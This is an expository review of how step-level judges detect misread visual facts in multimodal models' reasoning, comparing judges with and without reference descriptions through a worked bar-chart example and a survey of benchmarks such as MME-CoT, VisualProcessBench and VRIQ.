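# Detecting misread visual facts in reasoning steps, with and without a reference description

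## Visual misreadings in reasoning steps and the two ways to check for them

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes images as well as text. When asked a question about a chart, diagram or photograph, most current models write out a series of steps before they answer. Some steps report what the image shows, and others calculate or conclude something from those reports. If a report is wrong, the later steps can follow correctly from it and still lead to a wrong answer, so someone who checks only the logic will miss the error. Researchers have therefore built checkers that judge a solution one step at a time, both to find errors and to train better models. The checker is usually a multimodal model too, and the errors it can catch depend a good deal on what it has to compare each step with.

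Suppose a bar chart has two bars, A at 40 and B at 50, and the question is by what percentage the figure grew from A to B. A model writes:

1. A is 40.
2. B is 60.
3. The rise is 60 − 40 = 20.
4. Growth is 20 / 40 = 50%.

The true rise is 10 and the true growth is 25%. The subtraction and division are right, though, and the four lines agree with one another, so a checker can't find the mistake from the text alone. It needs either the chart or a written statement that B = 50. Real cases are similar. In one puzzle from *Do You See Me* (2025), a test of visual perception, a model counts seven black dots when the right count is four. The paper classifies this as correct reasoning on incorrect perception.

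Steps 1 and 2 are perception steps because each claims something about what the image shows. Steps 3 and 4 are inference steps, which draw a conclusion from earlier steps and make no new claim about the image. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Journey Before Destination* and hold that only a perception step can be faithful or unfaithful to an image. They also found correct answers that relied on steps that misread the image, so the final answer is not a reliable sign of whether the model read the image correctly. A sentence such as "since B is 60, the rise is 20" both reads a value from the chart and draws a conclusion from it. It counts here as a perception step because the chart can refute part of it.

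A misreading is a perception step that contradicts the image. It may misstate a value (B is 60) or a relation (A is taller than B), or invent an object (a third bar, C). *Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) similarly sorts visual errors into misread values, misunderstood structure and misidentified objects. In one of its examples, an existing checker rewarded a fluent step that assumed a "cylindrical hole" in a solid figure, though the picture has none. *MMErroR* (2026), a benchmark of faulty reasoning, adds misread symbols and separates all of these from errors in logic, background knowledge and understanding the question.

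### What a judge can compare a step with

One way to check a perception step is to compare it with text. A reference description is a text that states visual facts about the image, such as "A = 40, B = 50". A reference chain is a checked list of the visual facts and conclusions that lead to the right answer, so for the bar chart it would also contain the rise of 10 and the growth of 25%. With either reference, a checker can catch the misreading without seeing the image, because "B is 60" contradicts "B = 50". However, somebody has to write and check the reference for every image, and it cannot be used to check claims about anything it leaves out.

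The alternative is a reference-free judge, a multimodal model that labels the steps using only the image and the question. It needs no preparation and works on any image. But it has to read the chart itself, and it may misread the same bar that the solver misread. Uppaal and colleagues use such a judge, partly because older methods needed a ground-truth list of the objects in each picture. Their judge writes a detailed description of the image before labeling the steps. This description serves as a reference, but nobody has checked it, so it will contain any misreading the judge made.

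A judge may have the image or not, and a reference or not, which gives four conditions.

| Condition | What the judge has besides the question and the solution | How it could catch "B is 60" |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | The chart | By reading the height of B correctly |
| Reference only | "A = 40, B = 50" | By comparing two pieces of text |
| Both | The chart and the written facts | Either way, though the two may seem to conflict |
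| Neither | Nothing | By guesswork |

The condition with neither the image nor the written facts is a control. The judge can still find arithmetic errors, and implausible numbers may help it somewhat, but it has no evidence about the bars. The gap between "image only" and "both" measures how much the written facts help a judge that already has the image.

### Scoring a judge

Suppose a judge checks 100 reasoning steps, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong. It flags 12 of the wrong steps and 8 of the correct ones. Its detection rate is the share of wrong steps it flags, 12 out of 20, or 60%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct steps it flags, 8 out of 80, or 10%. Both rates matter, because a judge that flags every step has a detection rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%.

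Accuracy barely separates a useful judge from one that approves every step without reading it. The judge above is right on 84 steps out of 100, and the one that approves everything is right on 80. The usual remedy is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and wrong steps. F1 is the harmonic mean of two shares, so a low value of either pulls it down. For wrong steps, these are the share of flags that were justified and the share of wrong steps that the judge flagged. Both are 60% for the judge above, so its F1 is 0.60. The same calculation for correct steps gives 0.90, so its macro-F1 is 0.75. The judge that approves everything gets 0.89 on correct steps and 0 on wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

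*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced VisualProcessBench, a set of 2,866 solutions to image-based problems in which human annotators labelled 26,950 steps as correct, incorrect or neutral. When InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model from 2024, was used as the judge, it judged nearly every step correct. On a scale of 100, it scored an F1 of 76.8 on correct steps and 19.2 on incorrect ones, for a macro-F1 of 48.0, compared with 50 for random guessing.

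Wang, Guan and colleagues tested all four conditions on this benchmark in March 2026, using a judge they had trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 2025 model. Macro-F1 was 67.5 with both the image and written facts, 62.1 with the image only, 54.9 with the facts only, and 48.2 with neither. The last score is no better than chance, as one would expect. The 54.9 probably understates how well a judge can do with written facts alone, because another model had generated the facts from the image, nobody had checked them, and the judge had been trained with images.

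VisualProcessBench scores combine misreadings with errors of logic and arithmetic, so a macro-F1 of 62 does not show what share of misreadings the judge caught. Papers also compute the score differently. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) accepts a step as correct only if the step's score is above 0.8, and reports a pooled micro-F1 as its overall result. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and report macro-F1 throughout.

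### Whether the steps after a misreading are wrong

To score a judge on the bar-chart solution, someone first has to decide which steps are wrong. "B is 60" is certainly wrong. The rise of 20 is harder to classify because it doesn't match the chart but does follow from the steps before it.

*HumblePRM* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) labels such a step as correct. It presents a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution and is meant to teach other models not to answer when an image is too unclear. One training example asks which baseball team is playing. The perception step wrongly describes the uniforms as too blurred to read, and the next step concludes that the team can't be identified from them. The perception step is labelled False, but the conclusion is labelled True because each label takes the preceding steps as given. The final response, which declines to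 name the team, is labelled False. If preceding steps are also taken as given in the bar chart example, the 60 is wrong and the 20 is valid. The 50% is harder to label because the division is valid but the answer is wrong. HumblePRM's treatment of final responses suggests labelling it wrong.

*AudioProcessBench* (June 2026) uses the opposite rule for reasoning about sound recordings, where the same problem arises. If a step uses an earlier error as a "load-bearing premise", that step is also an error, of the same type as the earlier one. Under this rule, the steps that give the 20 and the 50% are both perception errors, even though neither step is a claim about the chart. A later step that retracts the mistake counts as correct.

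Other researchers avoid judging individual steps after the first error. Ong, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning*, discard every step after the first wrong one. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) argues that the correctness of a single later step is ill-defined once an error has occurred, and instead labels the whole solution up to each point. After "B is 60", every longer stretch of the solution counts as wrong. This rule is simple, but it handles a model that corrects its own mistake badly. If step 5 were "looking again, B is 50, so growth is 25%", the solution would reach the right answer but still be labeled wrong.

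That is why Wang and colleagues in *VisualPRM* asked annotators to label every step. But their published examples do not seem to follow one rule for steps that inherit an earlier error. In one, a solution misreads where a curve crosses the axis, and the comparison based on this reading is labeled Incorrect. In another, a solution picks the wrong two numbers to add, 54 and 32, and the step that adds them to get 86 is labeled Correct.

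The training data for VisualPRM's checker can also contain misread steps labeled as correct. A model wrote 16 continuations for each step, and the step counted as correct if at least one of them reached the right answer. The misreading "B is 60" would pass if a single continuation reread the chart and reached the right answer.

The choice of rule changes scores a lot. A judge that flags only "B is 60" has a macro-F1 of 1.0 on this solution if later steps count as valid given their premise. If they inherit the error, three steps are wrong, the judge's detection rate is one in three, and its macro-F1 falls to 0.5. The HumblePRM rule is more useful for finding misreadings because it puts the error where the false visual claim came in, while a flag on the 20 may mean only that the judge knew the right answer.

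### How common misreadings are

Even the best models of late 2026 still misread images. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that are easy for people, 316 of them with an image. Visual perception errors accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31% of wrong answers) and miscounted objects (23%). Claude Fable 5.2 assigned these causes and humans only spot-checked them, but a second model judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share of visual perception errors at 72%.

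The 73% is a share of errors and doesn't measure how often models err. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The selection of questions also matters, because they all came from ones that some model had already got wrong. Still, more reasoning does little to reduce this kind of error. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as solved only if the model answered every variant correctly in all four tries. When they cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic sets, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision sets.

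Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reported a similar figure earlier, in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*. They examined 200 errors by hand in July 2025 and attributed 67% of them to perception. Their model was a version of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, far weaker than any in the 2026 test, and the questions came from four benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. The closeness of 67% and 73% may well be a coincidence, but perception is the main source of error in both studies.

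Such shares also depend on the counting rule, for the same reason that step labels do. In Ong and colleagues' data, 86% of the error labels are perception errors (GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and o4-mini judged them, both models of 2025). But Ong and colleagues prompted the model to describe the image before reasoning and discarded everything after the first wrong step, so they didn't count logic errors that followed a misreading. *Seeing with You* (2026) instructs its classifier to label a response a perception error whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes, even if the reasoning also fails. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes over 80% of failures on logic tasks to wrong reasoning over visual information, in models from 2025 or earlier. This category is broader than misreading because it includes tasks such as spotting a visual pattern.

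Harder images leave much more room for error than the easy questions of *Humanity's First Exam*. On *HumanSightBench* (November 2026), a test of visual perception, all eight models first tested failed the same 461 of the 2,876 items in all three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, ranks first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities tested, but the best score by any model on recognising text content is 45.3%.

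## Checking steps against a reference chain

Researchers who write reference chains usually explain why a judge needs one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *MME-CoT*, point out that many visual reasoning questions are too hard for the judge itself. In their view, a model that can't solve a problem should not grade another model's solution unaided. Their own judge, the 2024 model GPT-4o, answered only 40.6% of the benchmark's reasoning questions correctly when they tested it as a solver.

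Grading is sometimes easier than solving, so the argument doesn't hold equally for every step. A judge can notice that 60 − 40 is not 30 even in a problem it couldn't solve. But to check a perception step, it must rely on its own reading of the image. In GPT-4o's solutions on this benchmark, about 73% of the statements about the image were correct. Without a reference, it would probably have made similar mistakes when judging.

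*LlamaV-o1* (2025), which introduced a visual reasoning model and a benchmark, criticises older automatic metrics that score a chain of reasoning without a reference. These metrics may give a high score to a chain like the bar-chart solution, where a small error ruins the later steps but the steps still follow in good order.

### How MME-CoT writes its references and grades steps

MME-CoT, from February 2025, has 1,130 questions on mathematics, science, text recognition, logic, space and time, and everyday scenes. Of these, 837 require reasoning and have references. To write each reference, Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the question and the correct answer and had it draft a rationale and captions. Annotators then used the draft to list the key steps, which are those needed to reach the answer, and cut each to its simplest form. If GPT-4o produced no sensible rationale, the annotators solved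 the problem themselves. If a problem had several solutions, they had to list them all.

This gave 3,865 key steps, of which 2,667 are conclusions and 1,198 are image captions. A typical question has about three conclusions and one or two captions, so a busy picture will contain much that the key steps don't mention. Annotators corrected a further set of captions that describe the image.

GPT-4o then graded each solution with two separate prompts. The first goes through the key steps and checks whether each one appears in the solution or follows directly from it, with every value matching. The second splits the solution into image captions, logical inferences and background information, and gives each step one of four labels:

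- **Match:** the step agrees with the reference.
- **Reasonable:** the step is not in the reference, but it is valid and contradicts nothing there.
- **Wrong:** the step is invalid or contradicts the reference.
- **N/A:** the step is background, such as a restatement of the question, and doesn't count.

Both prompts contain only text: the problem, the solution, the correct answer and the reference. The labels then give two scores:

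Recall = key steps found in the solution ÷ all key steps in the reference

Precision = captions and inferences labelled Match or Reasonable ÷ all captions and inferences in the solution

When a problem has several methods, recall uses the one that the solution matches best. The overall score is the F1 of precision and recall, which measures the quality of the solver's reasoning, not the judge's accuracy.

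For the bar chart, the reference would contain two captions (A = 40 and B = 50) and two conclusions (the rise is 10 and the growth is 25%). The second prompt should produce these labels:

| Step in the solution | Type | Reference | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is 40 | Caption | A = 40 | Match |
| B is 60 | Caption | B = 50 | Wrong |
| The rise is 20 | Inference | The rise is 10 | Wrong |
| Growth is 50% | Inference | Growth is 25% | Wrong |

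One of the four key steps appears in the solution, so recall is 1/4. One of the four graded steps is correct, so precision is also 1/4, and F1 is 0.25. The two inferences count as wrong because, under the prompt, a step's premises cannot contradict the reference. A single misreading therefore makes every step that relies on it count as wrong, whereas the rise of 20 would count as correct under the HumblePRM rule.

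Jiang and colleagues also report the scores for captions and conclusions separately, so readers can still see where the error came from. Here, caption precision is 1/2 and conclusion precision is 0. If the solver had instead read both bars correctly but divided the rise by 50 and got 20%, overall precision would be 3/4 and caption precision would be 1, which would rule out a misreading.

Precision and recall can also differ a lot. GPT-4o's solutions had a precision of 85.4% and a recall of 51.2%, with GPT-4o as the judge. Most of what it wrote was acceptable, but its solutions contained only about half of the key steps.

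### Mistakes a judge can make with a good reference

A step can be labeled incorrectly even when the reference is correct. In one published example, the question is which of two marked dishes on a table of food is healthier. The reference describes the second dish as chicken. Qwen2-VL-7B, a small 2024 model, described it as fried food, "possibly pancakes or waffles", and five of its six graded steps passed. QVQ-72B, a larger model from the same year, called it roasted potatoes, and all five of its graded steps passed, including the one about potatoes.

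Recall was 3/4 for both solutions, so GPT-4o found a key step missing, presumably the chicken, when it worked through the reference. It seems to have detected the missing chicken with one prompt but accepted the potatoes with the other. The potatoes may have passed because they fit the correct answer, that the other dish, a bowl of fruit and nuts, is healthier. The prompt allows unmatched steps that support the answer, although it also requires that they not contradict the reference.

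GPT-4o can also sort a step into the wrong category. In a geometry example, Qwen2-VL-7B's solution stated three side lengths that the reference lists as facts from the diagram. GPT-4o classified them as background information and so didn't grade them. When QVQ-72B's solution stated the same lengths, GPT-4o classified them as image descriptions and graded them. The lengths were right in both cases, but a wrong one in the first solution would not have counted against the caption score. These individual examples don't show how often such mistakes happen.

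### How an average hides a misreading

The benchmark in *LlamaV-o1*, from January 2025, has over 1,000 questions and 4,173 reference steps. GPT-4o drafted these steps too, and human reviewers corrected more than a quarter of the data. The judge compares the whole solution with the reference chain, rather than labelling individual steps, and gives ten scores, each from 1 to 10. Two scores measure faithfulness to the reference, one by step and one by detail. The others cover informativeness, repetition, hallucination, redundancy, coverage, alignment with the reference, common sense and missing steps. The final score is the average of all ten. The paper names GPT-4o as the judge, but its published code uses the smaller GPT-4o mini; both are 2024 models.

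One misreading lowers such an average only slightly. Suppose a long solution is perfect except for one misread value that doesn't affect the answer. Under the marking guidelines, a solution with "one or two minor hallucinations" still gets 7 or 8 for hallucination, and one with small deviations in detail gets 7 or 8 for faithfulness. If the judge gives 7 for both and 10 for each of the other eight criteria, the average is (2 × 7 + 8 × 10) ÷ 10 = 9.4.

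The bar-chart solution also scores higher than it should. A strict judge might give it 3 for each kind of faithfulness and for alignment, and 5 for informativeness, hallucination and coverage. It could still earn 10 on the other four metrics, because it has no repetition, unnecessary steps, missing steps or commonsense errors. Its average would be 6.4 out of 10, even though three of its four steps contradict the reference. Its F1 under the MME-CoT rules is 0.25.

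In an extreme case from the grading prompt itself, a sample output gives a wrong solution the lowest mark on eight attributes but 9 for both repetition and redundancy, so its concision raises its average to 2.6. The prompt also has the judge calculate the average, and another sample output incorrectly gives an overall score of 8.65 for ten marks that average 8.45.

To find misreadings, a reader would have to check the hallucination and faithfulness marks separately, and even these don't show which step is wrong.

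Both benchmarks also used GPT-4o to draft references, judge solutions and solve the problems as one of the tested models. In *LlamaV-o1*, GPT-4o had the highest step score, 76.68 out of 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored 72.12 for its steps, although it answered more questions correctly (61.35% against 59.28%). On MME-CoT, QVQ-72B and Virgo-72B answered slightly more reasoning questions correctly than GPT-4o but had lower recall. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that models with long reasoning skip intermediate steps. The references may also suit GPT-4o's way of breaking up a problem, since it wrote the first drafts.

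### Do more detailed references make judges stricter?

In *VERIFY*, Bi, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried three versions of a reference with the same judges. Their benchmark has 600 visual puzzles, mostly from China's civil service examination. In each puzzle, the solver works out the rule behind a set of figures and picks the missing one. The puzzles were too hard for models to draft usable reasoning paths, so three annotators wrote each path independently and settled their differences by discussion.

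The first version of the reference was this human path. For the second, a language model expanded the path and divided it into recognition (which visual elements matter), abstraction (what pattern they form) and deduction (which option fits). The third added human labels for the type of pattern, such as symmetry or rotation. For 40 puzzles, Bi and colleagues then had three language models rate how well the reasoning of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, aligned with each version. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the rating of the correct human path against its own expansion. All the ratings are out of 10 and leave out the final choice of option.

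| Judge | o1 against human path | o1 against expanded path | o1 against expanded path with patterns | Human path against expanded path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (2025) | 6.35 | 6.80 | 6.40 | 8.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (2025) | 6.60 | 8.10 | 7.80 | 8.65 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 8.20 | 8.35 | 8.20 | 9.85 |

Only 6 of o1's 40 answers were right, so these ratings look too high. Expanding the reference raised them with every judge, by as much as 1.5 points. The pattern labels lowered them slightly, but never below the rating given when the plain human path was the reference. With the larger DeepSeek judge, o1's reasoning scored within 0.55 points of the correct human path.

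Bi and colleagues also repeated the test with o1's final choice and the correct answer included. Most of the choices were wrong, so the ratings should have fallen, but both DeepSeek judges raised them by 0.25 to 1.45 points. Llama 3.3 lowered them by 0.15 to 0.25. Bi and colleagues suspect that a final choice makes the reasoning look more complete.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the reasoning was bad, and Bi and colleagues found that models sometimes reason correctly and then pick the wrong option. The sample is also small. Even so, the results suggest that extra detail in a reference doesn't help much if the judge only rates overall similarity. Two accounts of the same puzzle will share most of their content even if one of them miscounts the dots.

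For the full benchmark, Bi and colleagues used a reasoning model, QwQ (2024), to match the recognition, abstraction and deduction steps separately. They had no reference for the raw visual details that models reported, because checking every response by hand would have taken too long. Instead, they measured how often a model mentioned the elements that other models mentioned. A misreading shared by several models would raise this score.

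### References that mark regions of the image

A written reference can state that B = 50 without showing where on the chart to look. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (April 2026) adds the location in StepSTEM, a set of 283 graduate-level problems, mostly in engineering and physics. Experts wrote the solutions as a mix of text and visual steps, and drew boxes around the parts of the image that each visual step relies on. Solutions average 4.0 text steps, 3.3 visual steps and 5.0 boxes. There is a second solution for 72 problems and a third for 14, and a model is scored against the solution it matches best.

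The boxes are used to grade pictures that the solver generates while it reasons, such as an intermediate diagram. ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, converts each boxed region and many small windows of the generated picture into lists of numbers that represent their visual features. The score for the step is the similarity between the boxed region and the closest window. A penalty discourages the solver from reusing one generic picture. If the reference has three visual steps and the same picture is the best match for all three, the visual score falls by about 13%.

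Text steps are compared separately. Qwen3.5-9B (2026) measures how strongly the words of a reference step are connected to those of a predicted step, and an algorithm then finds the best alignment of the two chains. It can skip steps but not reorder them. The same model also marks each key point in the reference as present or absent in the whole solution. The final score combines these marks with the alignment scores.

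This method does not test whether a written step misreads the image. A solver that draws nothing gets zero for its visual steps, whether it writes "B is 60" or the correct "B is 50". Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, both from 2026, had the best accuracy on problems with written answers (38.29%) but scored zero on every visual measure because they produce only text. The comparison of text steps isn't designed to catch the misreading either, since "B is 60" and "B is 50" are closely related even though they disagree. The check for key points is more likely to catch it, because "B = 50" would be missing from the solution.

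Visual similarity also seems to be a weak sign of correct reasoning. Janus-Pro, an open model from 2025, scored 53.20 out of 100 for its individual visual steps but answered 0.37% of the written-answer problems correctly. GPT-5.4 paired with an image generator scored 61.83 and answered 33.21% correctly. The combined score is more informative. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it averaged 81.43 on solutions with correct answers and 64.73 on the rest. Three experts graded 20 examples from each of four models, and the automatic scores generally rose and fell with theirs.

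### Judges without the image

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that has to rely on the reference because it doesn't see the image or video. The benchmark, from October 2026, has 522 questions about images and videos that people can answer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. Human authors wrote a reference answer for each question and divided it into separate criteria, 723 in total. The judge, Claude Opus 5 (2026), receives the question, the answer to be graded, the reference answer and the criteria. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, and an answer passes only if it meets them all, so one false claim about a required fact fails the answer, whereas averaging the criteria would only lower its score.

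The judge has no image, so it can't replace the reference with its own reading of the scene, which would often be wrong on this benchmark. As a solver, Claude Opus 5 passed 30.5% of the tasks, compared with 93.1% for people. Guo and colleagues attributed 53% of 8,573 failures from various models to perception.

They then had two other 2026 models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, regrade the answers of five solvers. Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the verdicts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was at least 0.92. As solvers, the two extra judges had passed only 22.7% and 31.9% of the tasks. These results support Jiang and colleagues' argument well, since three models that fail most of these tasks can grade them consistently once they have the written answer. However, the judges graded only final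 answers, and judges that agree may still make the same mistakes.

### Checking a description against people's verdicts

In *VRIQ*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) compared their judge with people. For each of 209 puzzles made from pictures of real objects, GPT-5.2 drafted a reference description and human annotators corrected it. Each description covers what the panels and answer options show but doesn't reveal the rule or the answer, so it lacks the conclusions that a reference chain would include.

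The solver first describes the puzzle as if to someone who can't see it, then reasons and answers. GPT-5.2 (December 2025) compares this description with the reference and passes or fails it as a whole. A description fails if it has missing or wrong objects, invented content or a serious misunderstanding of the layout.

People checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on all 1,045 descriptions, 209 from each of five solvers, and agreed with 92.8% of them (kappa 0.86). Agreement was 89.0% for descriptions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), 91.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), 92.3% for GPT-4o, 93.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 97.1% for LLaVA-1.6 (2024).

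These figures are limited evidence that GPT-5.2 can reliably judge strong solvers' descriptions. GPT-5.2 passed 92.3% of GPT-4o's descriptions and agreed with people on 92.3%, so people must have passed at least 84.6%. A judge that passed every GPT-4o description unread would therefore have agreed with people at least 84.6% of the time. The pooled kappa is high partly because the sample also includes LLaVA-1.6, whose descriptions passed only 12.0% of the time and were probably easy to reject.

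A second judge, Claude Opus 4.8 (2026), agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of the descriptions, more often than people did. GPT-5.2 differed from people on about 75 descriptions and from Claude Opus 4.8 on only about 27, so on at least 48 descriptions both models gave the same verdict and people gave the opposite one. Comparing the two models would not have revealed these disagreements with people, even though the models come from different companies. Comparing the three judges in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* may miss similar disagreements.

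A model's description can also fail even when the model hasn't misread anything that affects its answer. The published percentages imply that Claude Opus 5's description failed on 30 puzzles and that it still answered 27 of them (90%) correctly, almost the same as its 91.1% accuracy when the description passed. The gap was much larger for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose accuracy was 69.2% after a passed description and about 23% after a failed one. Strong models may leave out details that they have read correctly, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues warn that a model can use a detail it never mentions. Their pass-or-fail verdict treats such an omission the same as a false statement. The step labels in MME-CoT distinguish the two, because a missing fact lowers recall while a false one lowers precision.

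## Which misreadings a reference chain misses

Even a perfect judge can use a reference to check only the claims that the reference covers. Coverage is the share of a solution's visual claims that the reference can confirm or refute. The bar-chart solution makes two visual claims, "A is 40" and "B is 60", so a reference that gives both heights has full coverage. With lower coverage, a judge may miss a misreading, flag the wrong step or reject a correct one.

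### Gaps in the reference for the bar chart

Suppose the annotators left out the height of B, so the reference contains only A = 40 and the answer, 25%. Under MME-CoT's rules, "B is 60" and the rise of 20 can both pass as Reasonable because neither contradicts the reference. The judge flags only the last step, "growth is 50%", because it contradicts the reference answer, although the division in that step is right. Precision is 3/4 and caption precision is 1. A solver whose only mistake was in the arithmetic would get the same two scores, so a reader can't detect the misreading from them.

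A careful judge could work backwards here, since 25% growth from 40 means B must be 50. That wouldn't help with a yes-or-no question such as whether B is taller than A, because a solver that reads B as 60 still gets the right answer.

Now suppose the chart has a third bar, C, at 30. The solver reads A and B correctly, also states that "C is 35", and answers 25%. The answer doesn't depend on C, so the reference chain leaves it out and the judge flags nothing. Jiang and colleagues also supply extra image captions, which might mention C, but they average only 1.9 per question. The misreading is harmless to someone who wants only the growth from A to B, but it matters more if someone uses the labels to train another model, which would learn from a false step marked as correct.

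A gap can also count against a correct solution. The solver might divide 50 by 40, get 1.25 and conclude that growth is 25%, without calculating the rise. A judge that accepts only steps matching the reference would mark the ratio wrong. MME-CoT's Reasonable label prevents this, so precision stays at 1. Recall still drops to 3/4 because the rise of 10 is missing, unless the annotators listed the ratio as a second method.

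The Reasonable label works well for the ratio because a judge can check 50 ÷ 40 without seeing the chart. It works less well for visual claims. If the solver writes that each gridline is worth 10, and the reference doesn't mention gridlines, a judge without the image can't tell whether this is true. It can accept claims that the reference doesn't cover or reject them, and either policy leads to mistakes:

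| Step that the reference doesn't cover | True? | If the judge accepts such claims | If the judge rejects them |
|---|---|---|---|
| "B is 60" | No | Missed misreading | Caught |
| "C is 35" | No | Missed misreading | Caught |
| "Each gridline is worth 10" | Yes | Correctly passed | False alarm |

MME-CoT has no label for a visual claim that the reference neither confirms nor contradicts. Such a label would at least show how much of a solution went unchecked.

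### Correct solutions that take another route

Before these benchmarks, He, Zhang and Roth (2023) had already objected in *SOCREVAL* that a text reasoning problem can have more than one good reference chain, and that human-written chains take a lot of labour. They had GPT-4 (2023) write its own answer, analyse the solution it was rating, and then give a score. On four sets of text problems, this raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.40 with a plain prompt to 0.58, which was higher than that of ROSCOE, an earlier set of metrics, even when ROSCOE had human-written references. The objection also applies to images, but the method carries over less well because the judge may misread the image when it writes its own answer.

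Listing several methods helps only if the annotators think of the one a solver uses. One MME-CoT problem asks for the shaded area where two triangles overlap inside a rectangle. The published six-step reference draws an extra line, splits the figure into two smaller rectangles and takes a quarter of each. QVQ-72B instead proposed finding the equations of the triangles' sides and the points where they cross. A solver that completed this calculation correctly might match only the last two reference steps, which give the area and the answer, for a recall of 1/3.

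Wang and Zhang (2025), in *RPTS*, avoid a fixed route by building a tree from the solver's own steps. GPT-4 first rewrites the solution so that each step has the form "premise + premise → conclusion". It then scores each inference from 0 to 1 according to whether the premises support the conclusion. For a conclusion drawn directly from an image, the score is instead its similarity in meaning to an annotated fact. The overall score is a weighted average:

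Score = sum of (weight × step score) ÷ sum of weights

Weight = 0.9^(height − 1)

A step's height is the number of links between it and the furthest clue beneath it in the tree. A step read directly from the image has a height of 1 and so a weight of 1, and later steps have slightly lower weights.

The ratio of 50 to 40 would get full marks under this method, since it follows from its premises. The original misreading would lower the total too little. If "B is 60" scores 0 and the other three steps score 1, the weights are 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.81, and the total is 2.71 ÷ 3.71 = 0.73. Wang and Zhang treat the reasoning behind a correct answer as flawed when its score is below 0.5, so 0.73 would pass. The misreading might not score 0, because this check, like the comparison of text steps in StepSTEM, measures similarity. If "B is 60" scored 0.9, the total would be 0.97.

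Wang and Zhang can also set the weights so that only steps of height 1 count, which lowers the bar-chart score from 0.73 to 0.5 and makes the misreading easier to notice. GPT-4's scores differed from human scores by 0.095 on average over 200 examples, the smallest gap of the five models tried. But the tree removes the need for a reference only in the inference steps. If a solver relies on the gridlines, its visual claim still needs a matching annotation, and without one it may get a low score even if it is true.

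### Charts and their data tables

Charts are the easiest images to cover, because a data table can list nearly every plotted value. Sinha, Frunza and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorable Chart Reasoning Agents via Verifiable Process Rewards*, use such tables to train small chart-reading models and to check their steps. A program, rather than a judge model, extracts the numbers from the first three steps of a solution and looks for each one in the table. A number counts as supported if it is within 5% of any cell, and the share of unsupported numbers is the hallucination rate.

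On EvoChart, a set of irregular real-world charts, Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025) had a hallucination rate of 31% when prompted to reason in steps. After training with rewards for the right chart type, table and reasoning, the rate fell to 18%. On the harder ChartQAPro, the rate fell from 46% to 34%.

This check would catch "B is 60", since 60 is more than 5% away from both 40 and 50. But it would accept "B is 40", because 40 is in the table as the height of A, and "B is 52", because 52 is within 5% of the true value. It would also count a correct rise of 10 as a hallucination if it came in the first three steps, because 10 isn't a plotted value. Such false alarms should be less common because the solver's required format puts data gathering before calculation.

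The program will accept a number read accurately from the wrong series, because that number is still in the table. For example, one EvoChart question depends on which line is third highest in 2012. The right line is the United States, but the untrained model picked Europe and a version trained on worked examples picked China.

Comparing the whole table cell by cell would catch this kind of error. Sinha and colleagues also score the table that each solver writes out before it reasons. On EvoChart, the table error rose from 0.99 to 1.22, on a scale from 0 to 2, while the hallucination rate fell. The table score requires exact matches and may penalise a different row order or a slightly wrong estimate, so the error could have risen even if the trained model didn't misread more bars. It's also unclear from the lower hallucination rate whether the model attached its numbers to the right labels.

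A table also leaves out most things that aren't values, such as colours and line styles. It isn't enough to check the claim "the blue bar is taller" unless it records which bar is blue.

### Diagrams

Besides values, a reference for a diagram has to list labels and relations, such as which letter belongs to which corner, which lines meet and which angles are right angles. The single caption for MME-CoT's geometry example, in which two solvers stated the same side lengths, gives the names of two triangles (DEF and ABC), three side lengths and an unknown. QVQ-72B's solution includes the claim that a small red square marks a right angle at C. A judge without the image can't check this claim because the caption has nothing about angles.

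The same solution repeatedly calls the smaller triangle ADE instead of DEF. The caption does cover this, yet GPT-4o (2024) passed 18 of the 19 steps it graded, so it rejected at most one step that uses the wrong name. The final answer was right. Wrong labels like this are easy to overlook because the solver can still put the correct lengths into the correct equation.

### Scenes and the evidence that annotators choose

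No list of facts about a photograph is complete, so annotators have to choose what to include. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses as its reference a box around the smallest piece of visual evidence needed to answer the question. Its benchmark, ViEBench, has 200 detailed images of shops, streets, industry and daily life. On average, the boxes cover 0.32% of the image for perception questions and 0.63% for reasoning questions.

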